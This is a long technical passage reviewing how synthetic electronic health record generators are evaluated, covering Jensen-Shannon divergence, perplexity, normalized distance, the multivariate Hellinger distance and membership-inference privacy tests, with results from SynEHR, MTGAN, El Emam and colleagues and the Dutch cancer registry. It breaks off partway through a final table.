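The per-visit frequency of a disease is the share of stays that include its code. The per-patient frequency is the share of patients who have the code in at least one stay. To calculate a JSD, researchers rescale the frequencies of all the codes so that they add up to 1.

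Suppose 100 patients have three stays each, and 20 of them have diabetes, which staff record at every stay. Diabetes then appears in 20% of stays and 20% of patients. A generator that assigns diabetes to a random 20% of stays would match the per-stay figure, but about 49% of its patients would have diabetes in at least one stay. Lu and colleagues tested four generators that produce sequences of stays, and all four had a higher JSD per patient than per stay.

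An older way to compare frequencies is to plot each code as a dot, with its real frequency on one axis and its synthetic frequency on the other. A perfect generator would put every dot on the diagonal. Unlike a JSD, the plot shows which codes have the wrong frequency. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Synthetic Electronic Health Record Data*, reviewed 48 generation methods and recorded code-by-code comparisons for MedGAN, a GAN from 2017, and for many of its successors. Thousands of rare codes crowd into the corner of the plot near zero, so Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Reproducible Research in Synthetic EHR Generation*, spread them out with a partly logarithmic scale.

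### SynEHR: two measures that rank generators differently

Researchers at Florida State University released *SynEHR* in August 2026. Their generator is a fine-tuned language model that writes a patient's next hospital stay from the earlier ones, including the time since the last stay. They compared three versions of it with 14 other models, using only the 1,795 MIMIC-III patients and 56,028 MIMIC-IV patients who had at least three stays.

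Their main measure is perplexity. The model receives part of a real record and assigns a probability to each code that actually came next. Over N codes,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × sum over all N codes of ln p(code) )

If the model gives every correct code a probability of 1/15, the perplexity is 15, the same as for an even choice among 15 codes. Lower perplexity is better. In the "longitudinal" version, the model receives only the earlier stays. The "cross-modality" version adds the other types of data from the same stay, such as the drugs when the model predicts the diagnoses. *PromptEHR* (2022) defined both prediction tasks, and *Synthesizing Multimodal Electronic Health Records via Predictive Diffusion Models* (2024) also reports both perplexities.

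Perplexity measures how well the generator predicts real patients' records, so someone who receives only a synthetic dataset cannot calculate it. They can still calculate the JSD, which evaluates the records the generator produces.

The table shows some of the results, with longitudinal perplexity. *EHR2Path* (2025) is a model built to simulate patients' paths through emergency departments, wards and intensive care. TabDDPM and MedDiff are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into data step by step.

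| Model | Lab items, MIMIC-III: perplexity | Lab items, MIMIC-III: JSD | Visit length, MIMIC-III: JSD | Diagnoses, MIMIC-IV: perplexity | Diagnoses, MIMIC-IV: JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHR2Path | 14.51 | 0.024 | 0.640 | 17.20 | 0.039 |
| TabDDPM | 56.48 | 0.113 | 0.046 | 122.40 | 0.218 |
| MedDiff | 401.92 | 0.201 | 0.425 | 703.49 | 0.014 |
| SynEHR with Llama 3.1 | 14.88 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 17.08 | 0.026 |
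| SynEHR with Qwen3 | 14.57 | 0.023 | 0.029 | 16.79 | 0.038 |

EHR2Path has the best perplexity for lab items but one of the worst JSDs for visit length. TabDDPM has nearly four times the perplexity but a much lower JSD for visit length. A model can predict the next test well and still generate visits that are too long or too short. For the frequency of lab items, EHR2Path beats TabDDPM on both measures.

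*SynEHR* doesn't define "visit length". The term probably means the number of codes in a visit, as it does for Jiang and colleagues, because a visit in *SynEHR* consists of a timestamp and sets of codes, with no discharge date.

MedDiff is a clearer case of disagreement because both measures concern the same variable. For diagnoses in MIMIC-IV, it has the lowest JSD of the 17 models but the second-worst perplexity. A program that ignored the patient's history and drew diagnoses at their overall frequencies would show the same pattern. The rank correlation between perplexity and JSD across all the models is only 0.18, but it rises to 0.67 without MedDiff and ScoEHR, another diffusion model.

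The measures rank the three versions of SynEHR, which differ only in the underlying language model, differently. The Llama version has the worst longitudinal perplexity of the three for all four data types in both datasets, but the best JSD in every comparison. This may be partly because perplexity is calculated per token. When a model splits codes into smaller tokens, each token is easier to predict, and Llama and Qwen split text differently. If a code takes three tokens, a perplexity of 15 per token corresponds to 15³, or 3,375, per code.

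Perplexity is also awkward for comparing different kinds of generator, because a GAN produces records without giving a probability for each code. The paper explains the calculation only for language models. Jiang and colleagues excluded such measures from their comparison because the measures favour models that predict one code at a time.

The paper's summary of its JSD results on MIMIC-IV is somewhat flattering to SynEHR. It reports that SynEHR's JSD is 33% lower than EHR2Path's for diagnoses and 54% lower for visit length. But MedDiff's JSD for diagnoses is about half of SynEHR's, and TabDDPM's JSD for visit length is less than half of SynEHR's.

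Another oddity is that MedGAN and a model called HALO have identical JSDs, to three decimal places, for visit length and time between visits in both datasets. This could happen if the researchers' versions of both models gave every visit the same length and spacing, but the paper does not comment on the match.

### Why the JSD barely registers rare diseases

Suppose a generator never produces a disease that makes up 0.1% of real diagnoses. The average distribution M contains half that share, so the disease contributes

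½ × 0.001 × log₂(0.001/0.0005) = 0.0005 bits

When a generator drops a rare disease completely, the other diseases' shares rise slightly, which adds almost nothing to the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). Doubling a common diagnosis from 4% to 8% gives a JSD of about 0.005 bits, ten times as much as losing the rarer disease.

With 13 diagnoses per stay, a disease that makes up 0.1% of diagnoses appears in about 1.3% of stays, so it isn't very rare. Parkinson's disease is roughly that common, affecting 1.5% of the MIMIC-III patients studied by Lu and colleagues.

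Lu and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the normalized distance. For d diseases, with real frequency P and synthetic frequency Q, it is

ND = (1/d) × sum over all diseases i of 2 × |P(i) − Q(i)| / (P(i) + Q(i))

The normalized distance averages a score for each disease, with equal weight for every disease, however common it is. A disease scores 0 if its frequency is exactly right, 0.67 if it is twice as common as it should be, and 2 if it is missing, so the average runs from 0 to 2.

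The JSD and the normalized distance differ greatly when many rare diseases are missing. The MIMIC-III training data contain about 210,000 diagnoses. If 1,000 of the 4,880 codes occurred once each and a generator omitted them all, the JSD would be only about 0.002 bits, but the normalized distance would be 0.41.

Lu and colleagues also built MTGAN, a generator designed to produce rare diseases more reliably. In each training round, they pick a target disease at random, with every disease equally likely, and MTGAN raises that disease's probability somewhere in the patient's history. It then draws each diagnosis at random according to its probability. Several earlier GANs rounded the probabilities instead, so a disease with a 3% probability always became a 0.

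| Generator, MIMIC-III | Codes produced, out of 4,880 | JSD per visit | Normalized distance per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTGAN | 4,431 | 0.134 | 0.656 |
| MTGAN, common diseases targeted more often | 3,339 | 0.141 | 0.989 |
| RDP-CGAN | 3,161 | 0.159 | 0.907 |
| T-CGAN | 2,344 | 0.160 | 1.294 |
| MedGAN | 1,356 | 0.234 | 1.675 |

The second row shows MTGAN with target diseases chosen according to their real frequency. It produced over 1,000 fewer codes, but its JSD hardly changed. RDP-CGAN and T-CGAN also have nearly the same JSD, although one produces about 800 more codes than the other.

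The normalized distance has the opposite weakness, because chance strongly affects it. Suppose a disease occurs once in the real data and a perfect generator would also produce it once on average. The disease still contributes about 0.9, because the synthetic dataset will often contain no cases or several. The paper lists 0 for real data, but that comes from comparing the data with themselves. It gives no sampling baseline, so we can't tell how much of MTGAN's 0.656 is due to chance.

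Better coverage of rare diseases may have helped with prediction. Lu and colleagues trained a model on MTGAN's records before training it on real ones, and its AUC for predicting Parkinson's disease in MIMIC-III rose from 0.688 to 0.705. The test set probably contained only about 20 patients with Parkinson's, so the improvement is uncertain.

### Seven generators and two simple baselines

Chen, Wu and colleagues reviewed the field and tested seven generators. Synthea and Plasmode are rule-based, although Plasmode also fits statistical models to real patients. MedGAN and CorGAN are GANs, PromptEHR is a transformer, and EHRDiff is a diffusion model. The seventh is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that compresses records and learns to generate new ones from the compressed form.

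The researchers compared these with two baselines. "Prevalence-based random" draws each disease independently at its frequency in the real records. "Resample" draws real patients at random, with repeats, and presents them as synthetic.

Each patient's stays were merged into one row, and the codes were merged into 595 disease groups. The prediction test was to use patients' other diagnoses to identify which of them had high blood pressure. The correlation error in the table combines the errors in the correlations between all pairs of diseases.

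| Generator, MIMIC-III | Largest error in a disease's frequency (percentage points) | Correlation error | Change in AUC from training on synthetic data | Real patients with an identical synthetic record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 0.4 | 4.4 | +0.007 | 71.7% |
| Prevalence-based random | 0.4 | 46.9 | −0.287 | 0.9% |
| CorGAN | 4.8 | 22.2 | −0.078 | 14.4% |
| MedGAN | 14.3 | 120.9 | −0.063 | 13.3% |
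| VAE | 30.8 | 44.1 | −0.086 | 8.5% |
| EHRDiff | 33.8 | 32.0 | −0.178 | 7.2% |
| Plasmode | 59.5 | 39.0 | −0.268 | 1.6% |
| Synthea | 72.1 | 47.3 | −0.149 | 0.8% |
| PromptEHR | 85.9 | 24.0 | −0.081 | 1.3% |

The prevalence-based baseline matched real disease frequencies far more closely than any generator did, with a largest error less than a tenth of CorGAN's. But its records were the worst for training the prediction model, because they contain no real links between diseases.

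The baseline also passed a test in which a logistic regression, trained to tell real records from synthetic ones, did no better than guessing (AUC 0.49). Logistic regression gives each disease a separate weight and adds them up, so it can't detect impossible combinations when every disease has the right frequency.

Chen, Wu and colleagues recommend different generators for different purposes:

- MedGAN for training prediction models.
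- CorGAN for studying associations between diseases.
- CorGAN or the prevalence-based baseline for disease frequencies, or CorGAN alone if the records will represent a different population from the training data.

The evidence that CorGAN preserves associations between conditions is fairly strong. In the real data, the odds of having cancer are 2.4 times as high for patients with obesity as for those without. The odds ratio is 2.9 in CorGAN's records and 38 in MedGAN's. The VAE produced no patients who had obesity without cancer.

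The case for MedGAN is weaker because it rests mainly on the test for high blood pressure. In the paper's supplement, CorGAN did better than MedGAN on three of four other conditions in MIMIC-III. However, some of those tests look too easy. Even the prevalence-based records gave an AUC of 0.995 for diabetes, perhaps because a single ICD code can map to several disease groups, and one of those groups reveals the diagnosis being predicted.

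The researchers also compared the synthetic records with MIMIC-IV. Even Resample matched it poorly, although it consists of real patients' records from the same hospital. One disease's frequency differed by 24 percentage points, and the logistic regression could distinguish Resample's records from MIMIC-IV's with an AUC of 0.90. One reason is that 17% of the MIMIC-III patients are newborns, while MIMIC-IV has none.

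To assess privacy, the researchers counted the disease groups in which each real patient differed from the nearest synthetic record. The median was eight for MedGAN, ten for CorGAN and 23 for Synthea. They also simulated an attacker who knows most of a patient's diagnoses and guesses 20 others from the nearest synthetic record. The attacker's F1 score was 0.57 with Synthea, 0.60 with Plasmode, 0.84 with CorGAN and 0.87 with MedGAN. Synthea never used the MIMIC patients, so a score of 0.57 is possible without any leak, and the concern is how far the GANs' scores exceed it.

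### Why a copy of the training data gets a perfect score

A generator that copied its training records would get a perfect score on the JSD, the normalized distance and every other measure of resemblance.

Resample comes close to this. It has the best or nearly the best score on every measure of resemblance, and a prediction model trained on its records did slightly better than one trained on the real training data. This was possible because Resample drew from all the MIMIC-III patients, including those in the test set. Several of the generators also trained on the full dataset, so their prediction results may be too high.

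The simplest check for copying is to count exact matches, but some occur by chance. Two patients with only one or two common diagnoses can easily have the same row. Synthea's records matched 0.8% of MIMIC-III patients and 5.5% of MIMIC-IV patients without copying anyone. Exact matches also miss partial copying. Jiang and colleagues found that the original PromptEHR program inserted half of a real patient's diagnosis codes into the synthetic record based on that patient, and they removed this step from their version.

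A better check uses held-out patients, whose records were not used to train the generator. If the synthetic records are systematically closer to the training patients than to the held-out ones, the generator has probably memorized some of its training data. Chen, Wu and colleagues had no held-out patients from MIMIC-III for the generators trained on the whole dataset, so they can't use distances to distinguish copying from ordinary resemblance.

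Jiang and colleagues kept some patients back and used two tests. The first starts from the share of records whose nearest neighbour is in their own dataset and not in the other one. For two similar datasets this share, called the adversarial accuracy (AA), is about 0.5. It is 0 if every record has an identical twin in the other dataset. The risk score is

risk = AA(held-out, synthetic) − AA(training, synthetic)

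The score is near 0 for a generator that has memorized nothing, because the two terms are about equal, and about 0.5 (0.5 − 0) for a complete copy of the training data. All five generators in the study scored below 0.01, within the study's acceptable range of anything under 0.03.

The second test is a membership inference attack on an equal mix of training and held-out patients. The attacker guesses that the half whose records are closest to a synthetic record were in the training data. These guesses were right 49% to 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. Accuracy rose for nearly all the generators as the researchers included rarer codes, which suggests that unusual diagnoses make patients easier to identify.

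Both tests produce averages, so they can miss a small number of copied patients. If a generator copied 1% of its training patients exactly, the attack's overall accuracy would rise by less than one percentage point, even though those patients would have no privacy.

### Rebuilding five generators with the full set of codes

Jiang and colleagues (June 2026) mainly aimed to make results from different generators comparable. The original programs relied on incompatible software, and only HALO ran with few changes. The researchers rebuilt MedGAN, CorGAN, PromptEHR and HALO in one package and added a small GPT-2 language model.

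They also used all 6,955 diagnosis codes in their MIMIC-III data. Earlier studies often kept only the first three digits, which leaves 1,071 codes and merges uncomplicated diabetes with diabetes that has damaged the kidneys.

| Generator | JSD | Real codes that appear in 10,000 synthetic patients | Codes per visit (real: 11.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO | 0.025 | 55.3% | 8.2 |
| MedGAN | 0.025 | 34.9% | 12.5 |
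| PromptEHR | 0.044 | 25.5% | 9.3 |
| GPT-2 | 0.055 | 32.3% | 9.2 |
| CorGAN | 0.150 | 21.1% | 12.6 |

HALO and MedGAN have the same JSD, but HALO produces about 1,400 more codes. Some missing codes are to be expected, because a code found in only one of the roughly 45,500 real patients has a 22% chance of appearing in a random sample of 10,000 of them. The study doesn't report how many codes such a sample would contain.

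When Jiang and colleagues divided the codes into ten groups by frequency, every generator matched the most common group well and did much worse on the rarest. PromptEHR's low coverage may partly come from an adjustment the researchers made to match the real frequencies. They multiplied the model's probability for each code by the square of that code's frequency in the training data, which heavily favours common codes.

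The study also concludes that HALO, PromptEHR and GPT-2, which generate separate visits, produce more realistic records than the two GANs, which merge each patient's history into one record. Classifiers correctly identified 82% to 84% of records for the first group and 93% to 97% for the GANs. But the study used a different type of classifier for each group, which may explain part of the gap.

CorGAN matched disease frequencies best of the seven generators in Chen, Wu and colleagues' benchmark but had the worst JSD in this study. This study used 6,955 codes instead of the benchmark's 595 broad disease groups, and the researchers had to redesign CorGAN's network for them. Either change could explain the reversal.

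MedGAN's JSD for diagnoses in MIMIC-III is 0.025 in this study, 0.234 per visit in Lu and colleagues' paper and 0.337 in *SynEHR*. The first study used nearly all patients, the second only those with more than one stay, and the third only those with at least three. The programs and codes also differed, and none of the papers gives the logarithm base. A new generator with a JSD of 0.1 would therefore look much better than MedGAN when compared with the second or third figure, but its JSD would be four times as high as the first.

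## Usefulness: which similarity measures predicted model performance on thirty health datasets

When two similarity measures rank the same generators differently, as they did for the MIMIC records, a hospital needs to know which one better predicts how useful the synthetic records will be. In *Utility Metrics for Evaluating Synthetic Health Data Generation Methods*, El Emam, Mosquera and colleagues (2022) tested how well six measures predicted the performance of prediction models. Their test was meant for an analyst who has one real dataset and must choose among several generators before knowing how people will use the synthetic records.

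### Thirty datasets, three generators and one task

The 30 datasets came from routine care, clinical trials, registries and observational studies, and held between 87 and 44,842 patients each. The researchers ran three generators on every dataset: a GAN, a Bayesian network with differential privacy, and sequential decision trees. Differential privacy adds noise to limit what the output can reveal about any one patient. Sequential decision trees generate one variable at a time, predicting each from the variables before it. Because a generator's output varies from run to run, the researchers produced 20 synthetic datasets for each pairing of generator and dataset, 1,800 in all, and averaged the results.

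The researchers used logistic regression to predict each dataset's outcome. They measured accuracy by AUC and by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which depends more on how well a model finds rare cases without false alarms. A generator's score was the absolute difference between the results on real and synthetic data. For example, an AUC of 0.80 on real data and 0.74 on synthetic data would give a score of 0.06.

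The paper describes cross-validation within each dataset, in which a model trains on two thirds of the records and predicts the rest. Models trained on synthetic records were therefore tested on synthetic records too, unlike in the usual "train on synthetic, test on real" design. A small difference in AUC means that the outcome is about equally predictable in the real and synthetic datasets, which could happen even if blood pressure predicts it in one and age in the other.

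### Six ways to compare whole records

All six measures compare many variables at once:

- **Maximum mean discrepancy** gives each pair of records a closeness score, near 1 for almost identical records and near 0 for very different ones. It adds the average closeness among real records to the average among synthetic records, then subtracts twice the average closeness between the two groups. Identical distributions give 0.
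- **The Wasserstein distance** works as it does for one variable, but with distances between whole records.
- **Cluster analysis** pools the two datasets, sorts the pool into groups of similar records and measures how far the share of real records in each group departs from their share in the pool.
- **Propensity mean squared error** uses a classifier that estimates the probability that each record is real. It averages the squared gap between that probability and 0.5, so it runs from 0, when the classifier can't tell the datasets apart, to 0.25.
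- **Prediction mean squared error** is the same calculation on records that the classifier did not train on, so memorizing records doesn't help the classifier.
- **The multivariate Hellinger distance** compares the correlations between variables, as explained below.

The study did not test the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) or any comparison of single variables, so it offers no direct evidence that a low JSD for age or diagnosis predicts usefulness.

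### How well each measure ranked the generators

For every dataset, each measure put the three generators in order from the smallest distance to the largest. The researchers then ranked the generators by their actual difference in AUC and checked the agreement with Page's test, a test for ordered groups. Let r₁ be the AUC rank of the generator with the smallest distance, r₂ that of the middle one and r₃ that of the generator with the largest distance. Each dataset contributes

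r₁ + 2r₂ + 3r₃

For each dataset, this value is 14 if the two orders agree completely, 10 if they are opposite and 12 on average for a random order. The total over 30 datasets, L, ranges from 300 to 420, with 360 expected by chance. Subtracting 360 from L and dividing by 60 gives the average rank correlation, which is easier to interpret.

| Measure | L for AUC | Average rank correlation | L for AUPRC | Average rank correlation |
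|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multivariate Hellinger distance | 398 | 0.63 | 409 | 0.82 |
| Cluster analysis | 396 | 0.60 | 405 | 0.75 |
| Prediction mean squared error | 396 | 0.60 | 397 | 0.62 |
| Wasserstein distance | 392 | 0.53 | 403 | 0.72 |
| Propensity mean squared error | 390 | 0.50 | 394 | 0.57 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 384 | 0.40 | 392 | 0.53 |

All six measures did better than chance. Even the weakest result, 384, would occur only about one time in a thousand if the measure had no relation to AUC. Combining the rankings of five measures gave 400 and 408, hardly different from the result for the Hellinger distance alone.

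The Hellinger distance narrowly came first. Its two-point lead on AUC is equivalent to two swaps across the 30 datasets, because swapping two neighbouring generators in one dataset's ranking changes the score by one point. The paper reports no test of whether the measures differ by more than chance.

L also doesn't show how often a measure picked the best generator. Without ties, a measure that scored 398 could have ranked all the generators correctly in as few as eight datasets or as many as 24.

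### What the multivariate Hellinger distance captures

For a single variable with real distribution P and synthetic distribution Q, the Hellinger distance H comes from

H² = 1 − sum over all categories i of √( P(i) × Q(i) )

The sum measures overlap. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share no category.

Whole records have far too many possible combinations of values to compute this sum directly, so El Emam and colleagues first fitted a Gaussian copula to each dataset. A copula describes how variables depend on each other, separately from how each variable is distributed. The usual method replaces each value with its percentile in its column, then converts the percentile to the matching point on a standard bell curve, so the median becomes 0 and the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96. It then calculates the correlations between the converted columns.

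Each dataset is now represented by one correlation matrix, R for the real data and S for the synthetic data. With d variables, the bell-shaped density for R is

(2π)^(−d/2) × |R|^(−1/2) × exp( −½ xᵀR⁻¹x )

where x is a converted record and |R| is the determinant, a number that is 1 when the variables are uncorrelated and falls towards 0 as the correlations strengthen. The overlap is the integral of the square root of the two densities multiplied together. That square root is itself bell-shaped, with ½(R⁻¹ + S⁻¹) in place of R⁻¹, and integrating it gives

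overlap = ( |R| × |S| )^(1/4) / |½(R + S)|^(1/2)

H = √(1 − overlap)

Suppose two variables have a correlation of 0.6 in the real data and 0 in the synthetic data. For two variables, the determinant is 1 minus the squared correlation, so |R| is 0.64, |S| is 1 and the determinant of the average matrix is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The overlap is about 0.938 and H is 0.25. Comparing each variable separately would show no difference if both marginals matched.

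The copula version has the opposite weakness because it gives every column the same bell-shaped distribution. Making all the synthetic patients 20 years older would leave H unchanged, so this version can supplement comparisons of single variables but can't replace them.

The measure also misses patterns that involve three variables at once. Suppose half of patients have gene variant A and half have B, doctors give drug X or Y at random, and patients recover only if they have A and get X, or have B and get Y. Recovery is then uncorrelated with the gene and with the drug, even though the two together determine it. A generator that assigned recovery by coin toss would have an H of 0. Ordinary logistic regression, which adds up a separate effect for each variable, would also miss the pattern. This may partly explain why the measure did well in a study that used only logistic regression.

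Papers use the name "Hellinger distance" for different calculations. *Comprehensive evaluation framework for synthetic tabular data in health* computes it for each variable separately, and the 2022 result does not apply to that version. *A method for generating synthetic longitudinal health data* uses the multivariate version and calls it "highly predictive" of usefulness for logistic regression, but a ranking of three generators cannot support a claim that strong.

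### Would always choosing the same generator have worked as well?

The three generators were easy to tell apart. El Emam and colleagues chose them partly because they expected large differences in usefulness, and the noise in the Bayesian network would tend to make its data less useful. A hospital comparing two versions of one GAN would have a harder choice, because the two would probably differ less.

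Aetion's *Utility Metrics for Evaluating Synthetic Data Generation Methods* (2022), a company summary of the study, reports that the tree-based generator "consistently had the highest utility". If that means on every dataset, always ranking that generator first and ordering the other two at random would have scored 405 on average, without using the data. That is better than all six measures did on AUC, and only the Hellinger distance beat it on AUPRC. If the tree-based generator won less often, this rule would have scored lower. The study would have been more convincing with the rule as a baseline, because the measures are worth computing only if they improve on it.

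According to the summary, Replica Analytics, a synthetic-data company, developed the tree-based method. El Emam co-founded the company and holds equity in it, two of the three co-authors worked there, and it partly funded the research. The paper discloses all of this. The connection is a good reason to want a replication by people with no product in the comparison, though it doesn't invalidate the rankings.

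Even a perfect ranking wouldn't show that the top-ranked generator is good enough, since all three could be poor. The study also doesn't convert a distance into an expected loss of AUC, which would be difficult because H depends on the number of variables. H rises from 0.25 for one pair of variables with the fault in the example above to 0.69 for ten unrelated pairs with the same fault.

Later surveys are more pessimistic. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) calls statistical fidelity "not a good predictor" of performance on later tasks, citing work from 2023. *A Comprehensive Survey of Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) makes the weaker claim that high fidelity does not always lead to good performance. The 2022 results are consistent with this weaker claim, because average correlations of 0.4 to 0.8 allow many exceptions.

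### 2025: adding variables to twelve medical datasets

El Emam also co-authored a much larger study, *Should we synthesize more than we need* (Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked whether a data holder should synthesize a whole database or only the variables a user needs. They chose between 6 and 20 core variables for a prediction task in each of 12 medical datasets, which included hospital discharge records from five American states. They then added up to 120 other variables in many combinations, which produced 6,354 versions.

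The researchers trained seven generators on 10,000 records of each version, and each generator produced ten synthetic datasets per version. They kept only the core variables of the output and measured fidelity with cluster analysis, one of the better measures from 2022, rescaled so that 1 is best. This time they trained models on synthetic records and tested them on 10,000 real ones.

For most generators, the extra variables made no clear difference to fidelity or prediction. For the exceptions, fidelity and usefulness did not decline together. The table shows the estimated effect of one added variable, multiplied by 120.

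| Generator | Change in fidelity | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial random forest | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| Robust variational autoencoder | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Normalizing flow | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Of the generators, the random forest lost the most fidelity and the normalizing flow lost the most AUC. The flow's loss of fidelity was not statistically significant, so an analyst who monitored only fidelity would probably have missed that its records had become less useful. Pilgram and colleagues conclude that reduced fidelity did not translate into reduced usefulness. For the random forest, the evidence is borderline, since the 95% confidence interval for its change in AUC just excludes zero but the p-value, calculated by another method, is 0.066. When a neural network was used as the prediction model instead, the random forest's AUC did not fall at all.

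These results contradict the 2022 study less than they may seem to. The earlier study compared very different generators on the same data. Pilgram and colleagues followed one generator at a time through changes that mostly had tiny effects, which a measure can fail to track even if it works for comparing very different generators. They also ran 49 significance tests on fidelity and usefulness at the 5% level, so two or three of the nine significant results could be due to chance.

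The same synthetic records were generally better for prediction than for reproducing the estimated effect of a particular variable. Those estimates can differ from those from the real data even when each variable, taken on its own, has a matching distribution.

### 2026: eleven generators and 33 measures

*Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care* (Nanevski, Mohebi and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 generators on nine datasets. Seven were medical, one came from a psychological questionnaire, and one was the American census data that many machine learning papers use. The "real" heart failure data were synthetic, so for that dataset the study measured how well the generators reproduced another generator's output.

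No generator was best throughout. Three generators with differential privacy did worse than the others on nearly everything except privacy, while an adversarial random forest and a diffusion model called TabDiff usually scored highest on fidelity and usefulness. The researchers could not predict the best generator from simple features of a dataset, such as its size and share of yes-or-no variables. However, nine datasets are too few to rule out a relationship.

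Nanevski and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of measures that account for most of the variation in the scores, to see which measures move together. In the first component, fidelity and usefulness rise together while privacy falls. In the second, usefulness rises while most fidelity measures fall. The two components together account for only 45% of the variation. Fidelity and usefulness are therefore related in these data, but there is also a substantial pattern in which they move in opposite directions.

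The paper suggests that the first component could serve as a shortcut for choosing a generator, because it ranks generators much as the median of the fidelity and usefulness scores does. The rank correlation is at least 0.70 in eight of the nine datasets and 0.10 in the other. But of the 33 measures, 13 concern fidelity, 19 concern privacy and only one, an F1 score, concerns usefulness. The median therefore reflects fidelity almost entirely, and the agreement doesn't show that the shortcut finds the generator with the most useful records. *Anonymized but Useful Synthetic Tabular Health Data* used the 33 measures to select a generator for a dataset on patients' risk of falling.

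The 2026 results cast some doubt on the idea that one generator consistently performs best, but they can't refute it because the study did not include sequential trees. The fidelity measures it describes also leave out the multivariate Hellinger distance, so the main finding of 2022 still lacks an independent test of this kind.

### What a small divergence guarantees

In these studies, synthetic records that were more similar to the real ones tended to be more useful. The JSD also provides a mathematical guarantee that holds for any data, though it is weaker than most people would guess.

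Let V be the total variation distance between P and Q, the largest gap in probability for any event. The average distribution M lies halfway between them, so the largest gap between P and M is V/2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that a gap between two distributions is never larger than the square root of half their Kullback-Leibler divergence in nats. Applied to P and M, this gives

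V/2 ≤ √( KL(P, M) / 2 ), and therefore KL(P, M) ≥ V²/2

The same holds for Q and M. The JSD, here J, is the average of the two divergences, so J is also at least V²/2. Turned round, this is

V ≤ √(2J)

A JSD of 0.01 bits (0.0069 nats) allows a gap of up to 11.8 percentage points between real and synthetic rates. Actual gaps can come close to this limit. For example, a condition that affects 44.1% of real patients and 55.9% of synthetic ones has a JSD of almost exactly 0.01 bits.

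For rarer events, the possible gap is smaller in percentage points but can be proportionally larger. At the same JSD, a complication could affect 1% of real patients and 4.8% of synthetic ones.

The guarantee covers only the variables included in the JSD, so a value of 0.01 for age limits errors in age but not in deaths. It would extend to prediction models if the JSD of the full joint distribution, including the outcome, were known, because a model's mistakes are an event like any other. If that JSD were also 0.01, a model that is correct for 85% of synthetic patients would be correct for between 73% and 97% of real ones.

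Training on synthetic records could produce a model whose error rate on real patients is up to 24 points higher than that of the best available model of its type, even with unlimited synthetic data. The synthetic data may understate the chosen model's error rate by 12 points and overstate the better model's by another 12, which can make the worse model look best.

Errors in small groups affect the joint JSD even less. Suppose 1% of patients have a certain disease, and all of them survive in the real data and die in the synthetic data. If everything else matches, the joint JSD is 0.01 bits.

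### Why the joint divergence of long records is out of reach

The joint JSD would be useful, but no realistic dataset is large enough to calculate it directly for records with many variables. For twenty yes-or-no variables, chance alone would produce a JSD of about 0.001 bits between two samples of 378 million patients each, if every combination occurred reasonably often. With fewer patients, the divergence due to chance quickly becomes much larger than any real difference between the datasets. If every record is unique, even two random halves of the same real data have a calculated JSD of 1 bit.

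A classifier partly solves this problem. If it correctly labels a fraction a of the records in an equal mix of real and synthetic ones, V must be at least 2a − 1, apart from sampling error. Jiang and colleagues' classifiers correctly labelled at least 82% of records for HALO, one of the generators trained on MIMIC. If the mix was equal, V was at least 0.64 and the joint JSD was at least about 0.3 bits, although the JSD for HALO's diagnosis codes was only 0.025. A better classifier might raise both lower limits.

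Another compromise is to compare small sets of variables. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating synthetic data with differential privacy, describes a score that averages the total variation distance over sets of one to five variables, using real records set aside for the purpose. This catches many wrong combinations, including the gene and drug example. It doesn't measure patterns among six or more variables, and the average can hide one badly wrong set because there are so many sets. A dataset with 45 variables, for example, has 1,221,759 sets of five.

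The 2025 survey of deep learning approaches cites evidence that the JSD is unstable for continuous values such as blood test results, especially when the real and synthetic values don't overlap.

### The Dutch cancer registry's synthetic patients

A dataset of about this size shows these limits in practice. The Netherlands Comprehensive Cancer Organisation, which handles requests for the national cancer registry's data, released a synthetic version of its breast cancer records with around 45 variables. Vallevik and colleagues later interviewed the team about how it had checked the synthetic records.

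The organisation wanted to show outsiders what the registry contains and let them write software without access to real patient records. Its priority was privacy, so before training a generator, the team removed rare cases, minority groups, patients under 18 and other outliers, merged some continuous values into categories, and kept only one tumour per patient. The team tried histograms, GANs and Bayesian networks, and chose a Bayesian network with differential privacy.

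The team compared single variables using plots and the Jensen-Shannon distance, and combinations of columns using correlation plots and the divergence. It did not try to reproduce whole records faithfully because, with 45 variables, nearly every patient is unique and a faithful copy would have exposed real people.

Prediction models performed well for some target variables and badly for others, because only some variables kept their relationships to the rest in the synthetic data. Survival curves varied more in the synthetic data than in the real data.

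After the release, a student analyzed the synthetic patients and found that the results differed quite a bit from those in a published paper on American breast cancer patients. Other students compared the data with an American dataset and also found that the synthetic patients lacked clinical realism.

The generator is only one possible cause. Dutch and American patients may differ in age, screening and treatment, and the team had deliberately removed unusual patients before giving the generator any data. Running the student's analysis on the real Dutch records would separate these explanations. The organisation had also warned on its website that results might differ from the real data and that nobody should use the dataset for clinical decisions or policy. The dataset's stated purpose is to help people write software that will later run on the real registry, and for that, correct column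 names and plausible values matter far more than a correct survival estimate.

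## Relations between variables: two 2026 studies of records whose individual variables match

The Dutch registry team checked single columns and pairs of columns, but students still found its synthetic patients clinically unrealistic. Two studies from 2026 looked for this kind of fault directly. One searched synthetic hospital records for contradictions, and the other tested whether synthetic patients preserve the causes of heart disease.

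### Shuffling one column

In the 100-patient example used earlier to explain joint distributions, shuffling the pregnancy column but not the sex column would produce the fault in its simplest form.

| Patients | Original | After shuffling (average) | Contribution to the joint JSD (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant women | 10 | 5 | 0.006 |
| Women who are not pregnant | 40 | 45 | 0.001 |
| Men who are not pregnant | 50 | 45 | 0.001 |
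| Pregnant men | 0 | 5 | 0.025 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 0.033 |

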